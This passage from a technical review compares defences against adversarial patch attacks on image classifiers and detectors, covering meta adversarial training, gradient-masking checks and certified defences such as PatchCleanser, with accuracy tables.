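The network trained with full location optimization was the most robust of the four main networks. Its error rose from 8.8% on clean images to 45.1% under full location search. These figures come from 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two mean little. For example, full location search raised the corner-trained network's error slightly less than the random version did, although it tries more moves.

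Errors were much lower on GTSRB, where the two networks trained with location optimization misclassified 10.4% and 10.6% of the traffic signs under full location search, compared with 98.8% for the undefended network. Rao and colleagues reported the effect of more steps only for CIFAR-10, so it is unclear whether more steps would raise the two trained networks' errors as sharply on GTSRB.

GTSRB itself seems harder to attack with patches than CIFAR-10, probably because Rao and colleagues kept patches out of the centre of the image. Saxena and colleagues' normally trained CNN misclassified at least half of the signs when the centre was masked, but only about 3% when the mask was at the border. Most of the evidence that tells signs apart is thus in the centre, so the patches covered little of it and had to work almost entirely by adding evidence for a wrong class. Objects in CIFAR-10 often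 extend into the border, where a patch can remove evidence as well as add it. The number of classes can't explain the difference, because GTSRB has 43 and CIFAR-10 has 10, and more wrong classes should make an attack easier.

The margins may also start out larger on signs. Signs of one type look nearly identical, unlike photographs of dogs, and the networks make about a quarter as many errors on clean signs as on clean CIFAR-10 images.

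### Testing for hidden gradients

A network can also withstand a gradient attack because its gradient is obscured, which is known as gradient masking. Metzen and colleagues checked for this in several ways when they evaluated meta adversarial training (MAT) on Tiny ImageNet.

The gradient attacks ran for 2,500 steps and were repeated with 21 combinations of settings. Each step used a new batch of 64 images, so the patch couldn't be tailored to a few images. The step size shrank to a hundredth of its starting value during the search, which allowed large changes early and fine adjustments later. No attack started from MAT's own stored patches, because that might have biased the result.

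The earlier-patch attack tests whether training removed the harmful patches or only made them harder to find. Metzen and colleagues ran it after each of the 75 training epochs. Every five epochs, they also ran a search starting from random colours to add new candidate patches.

The value of this attack is clearest for three simplified versions of MAT. The table shows their accuracy under each attack.

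| Version | Noise start | Image start | Smooth | Earlier patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MAT | 56% | 55% | 53% | 55% |
| One update per patch instead of five | 55% | 53% | 53% | 46% |
| Stored patches replaced completely after each search | 57% | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| No target classes | 56% | 56% | 56% | 50% |

Under the first three attacks, the simplified versions look about as robust as full MAT, and two of them look slightly better. The earlier-patch attack lowers their accuracy to between 46% and 50%. Patches from earlier in training therefore still worked on these networks, although new searches no longer found any as harmful. Against full MAT, the earlier patches did no more damage than the new ones.

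The query-only attack tries random changes and keeps those that help it. It has less information than a gradient attack, so it should normally do less damage. If it does more, the gradients are probably misleading. Under the query-only attack, accuracy was 57% with MAT, 27% after universal adversarial training, 26% after shared adversarial training, 23% after image-specific training and 5% for the standard network.

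The comparison reveals a problem for universal adversarial training. Random changes did considerably more damage to that network than the noise-start gradient attack, which had left it with 41% accuracy. For MAT, the query-only attack did less damage than any gradient attack, and there is no sign that the gradients kept those attacks from finding harmful patches.

Accuracy under the query-only attack isn't enough to show that a network is robust. The attack makes random changes to the patch, which is an inefficient way to search 1,728 adjustable colour values. The network with image-specific training kept 23% accuracy under this attack but only 6% under the best gradient attack.

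Full MAT's worst accuracy, 53%, is six points below its clean accuracy, and part of that loss may come simply from the patch covering 14% of the image. This is strong evidence of robustness to universal patches. The 53% can't be compared with the 45.1% error that Rao and colleagues found, because they adapted their patches to each image, while Metzen and colleagues tested only universal ones.

### What survival says about region weights

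Let $M$ be the margin outside the patch and let $C_T$ be the most that a search of $T$ steps can make the patch add for a rival class. If the prediction survives the search, then

$$M > C_T .$$

The attack's result therefore puts a bound on how much the patches it found could contribute, relative to the evidence in the rest of the image. It doesn't measure the patches' contribution or that other evidence, and it doesn't settle how much patches found by a longer search could contribute.

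Suppose that in two networks, the image outside the patch favors the correct class by a margin of 45. In the first, training has limited the patch's total contribution against that class to 40, and an attack reaches this limit within 200 steps. The second has only learned to discount familiar patterns, and an attack raises the patch's contribution to 20 after 100 steps, 44 after 1,000 and 60 after 5,000. Both networks survive a 1,000-step attack, but only the first is safe against longer ones. A third network could let the patch contribute 80 and still survive because its margin outside the patch is 90.

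A low limit on each region's influence should make error level off early as the attack takes more steps, but the error of Rao and colleagues' random-place network rises fastest after the first 100 steps. If this network learned a limit, the limit was too high to protect more than half of the images. MAT behaves more like a network with a low limit, since its accuracy depends little on the attack's starting pattern or settings. But this is weak evidence for a limit, because the attack used a universal patch, which can't exploit the weaknesses of a particular image.

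Recording the two quantities during the attack would show better than accuracy does whether the network has learned a general limit on the patch's contribution or has learned to discount familiar patterns. If the contribution stops growing while the search continues from many different starts, the network has probably learned a limit. If it keeps growing slowly, the search is still finding patterns that the network doesn't discount.

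### Adaptive tests since 2025

Recent adaptive evaluations have focused on object detectors. Li and colleagues found that PBCAT made a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone more robust to adversarial clothing, even when the attacks took the defence into account. They also found that defences which filter the image or the network's features, without adversarial training, can be vulnerable to such attacks. This is good evidence that patch training can withstand adaptive attacks in a modern CNN, although part of PBCAT's robustness comes from the whole-image noise in its training.

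In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences on 11 detectors, using 13 kinds of patch attack and 94,000 patched images. They concluded that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, and that defences with complex or random components held up relatively well. Nine of the defences locate the patch, filter it out or reconstruct the image, and the other two are certified defences. None trains the detector against patches that adapt as it learns, so we can't tell from the benchmark how PBCAT or MAT would have ranked.

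The most detailed tests of patch training for classifiers still appear to date from 2020 and 2021. Later papers sometimes dismiss the method without retesting it. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists Rao and colleagues' training among empirical defences, which it says "often fail under stronger or adaptive adversaries", but its experiments compare only certified defences.

### Robustness that can be proved

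A certified defence can prove, for some images, that no patch up to a stated size will change the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are classified correctly and have such a proof. This share is a lower limit on accuracy under any such patch attack, whereas testing with attacks gives only an upper limit.

The certified defence closest to patch training is that of Chiang and colleagues. For a given patch position, they let every pixel inside the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and keep the others fixed. They then calculate the range of values that each unit in the next layer could take, and continue through the network. In a layer with weights $W$, the half-width of the ranges grows from $d$ to $|W|d$. At the output, no patch in that position can make rival $r$ overtake the true class $t$ if

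$$\underline{z}_t - \overline{z}_r \ge 0,$$

where $\underline{z}_t$ is the lowest possible score of the true class and $\overline{z}_r$ is the highest possible score of the rival. Training raises this difference for the worst positions. Chiang and colleagues thus replace the estimated effect of a patch with a proven bound, but the bound is loose because it treats all units as if they could reach their extremes at the same time. On CIFAR-10, with patches covering 2.4% of the image, the method certifies 30.8% of the images and lowers clean accuracy to 47.8%.

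*PatchCleanser* gets much better results by classifying masked copies of the image. If all the copies get the same label, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority, adds a second mask at each position in turn, and returns that copy's label if it never changes. If no copy passes, it returns the majority label.

The proof assumes that the network classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Take any patched version of that image:

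- The mask that covers the patch yields the correct label, and adding a second mask never changes it. If the correct label is in the minority, this copy passes the second round.
- A copy with a wrong label must still show some of the patch. Adding the mask that covers the patch changes its label to the correct one, so this copy fails the second round.

The copies can't all get the same wrong label either, because the one with the patch covered gets the correct label. The defence therefore always returns the correct label, even if the attacker knows exactly how it works.

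This certificate shows that the evidence outside any two masks is enough to identify the object. Checking every pair of masks on a patch-trained network would therefore be a good test of whether training made it draw on more of the scene, and the result wouldn't depend on the strength of an attack. The certificate doesn't show how the network weighs a visible patch, because the argument depends on covering the patch.

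The table shows certified results for patches that may be anywhere in the image. The figures for PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, come from a comparison in *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

| Defence | Images | Patch area | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser with ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 97.8% | 78.8% |
| PatchCleanser with ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 2% | 81.6% | 53.0% |
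| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE with a vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 98.2% | 80.9% |
| PatchCURE with a vision transformer | ImageNet | 2% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| PatchCleanser with a mask-trained ResNet-50 | GTSRB | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

Rao and colleagues' network with full location optimization kept 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack, well below the 78.8% that PatchCleanser certifies. These figures don't rank the two defences fairly, because Rao and colleagues' patches covered 6.25% of the image but never its centre, and their ResNet-20 was much smaller than PatchCleanser's ResNet-50 and wasn't pretrained on ImageNet. More importantly, a better attack could lower the 54.9% but not the 78.8%, although the certificate gives no guarantee against patches too large to fit inside a mask.

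PatchCleanser is also slower than a patch-trained network. In its most accurate setting, it takes 0.67 seconds per ImageNet image with a vision transformer. A faster setting takes 0.08 seconds but lowers certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%.

The certified results also support the explanation that Rao and colleagues' errors on traffic signs were so low because the centre of the image was protected. PatchCleanser's masks cover about 9% of the image on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and they can cover the centre. With their normally trained CNN, Saxena and colleagues couldn't certify any of the 651 speed-limit signs. Even after mask training, ResNet-50 reaches 60.0% on signs, compared with 78.8% on CIFAR-10. Signs are therefore harder than CIFAR-10 when the defence has to handle a hidden centre, the opposite of what Rao and colleagues found.

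Accuracy under attack can be well above the certified figure. Saxena and colleagues' ResNet-50 with masking classified 85.7% of patched signs correctly, but they had optimized those patches against the network without masking. Its accuracy under the best adaptive attack therefore lies between the certified 60.0% and 85.7%.

*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) raised a vision transformer's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 52.5% to 57.7% with mask training that targets the failures that occur during PatchCleanser's certification. These figures are for patches covering 3% of the image and a small set of masks.

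Lyu and colleagues report the highest figures, 75.5% on ImageNet with 2% patches and 96.4% on CIFAR-10 with 2.4% patches, but these need some caution. Their defence classifies masked copies of the image, using one round of masks arranged so that exactly $k$ masks cover any patch. If the copies disagree and one label appears exactly $k$ times, the defence returns that label. An attacker who can influence the copies whose masks don't cover the patch might make exactly $k$ of them agree on a wrong label, and the rule as described doesn't seem to prevent this. PatchCleanser needs its second round of masks for this reason.

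PatchCleanser's certificate also has a practical limit, because checking it requires the clean image and its true label, while a deployed system receives only an image that may already contain a patch. Zhou and colleagues proved that earlier masking defences can never certify an image once a patch has made the underlying network misclassify it, and they extended the method to combinations of up to four masks. On ImageNet photographs that a 16-by-16-pixel patch had made the network misclassify, their defence returned the correct label with a certificate 35.1% of the time.
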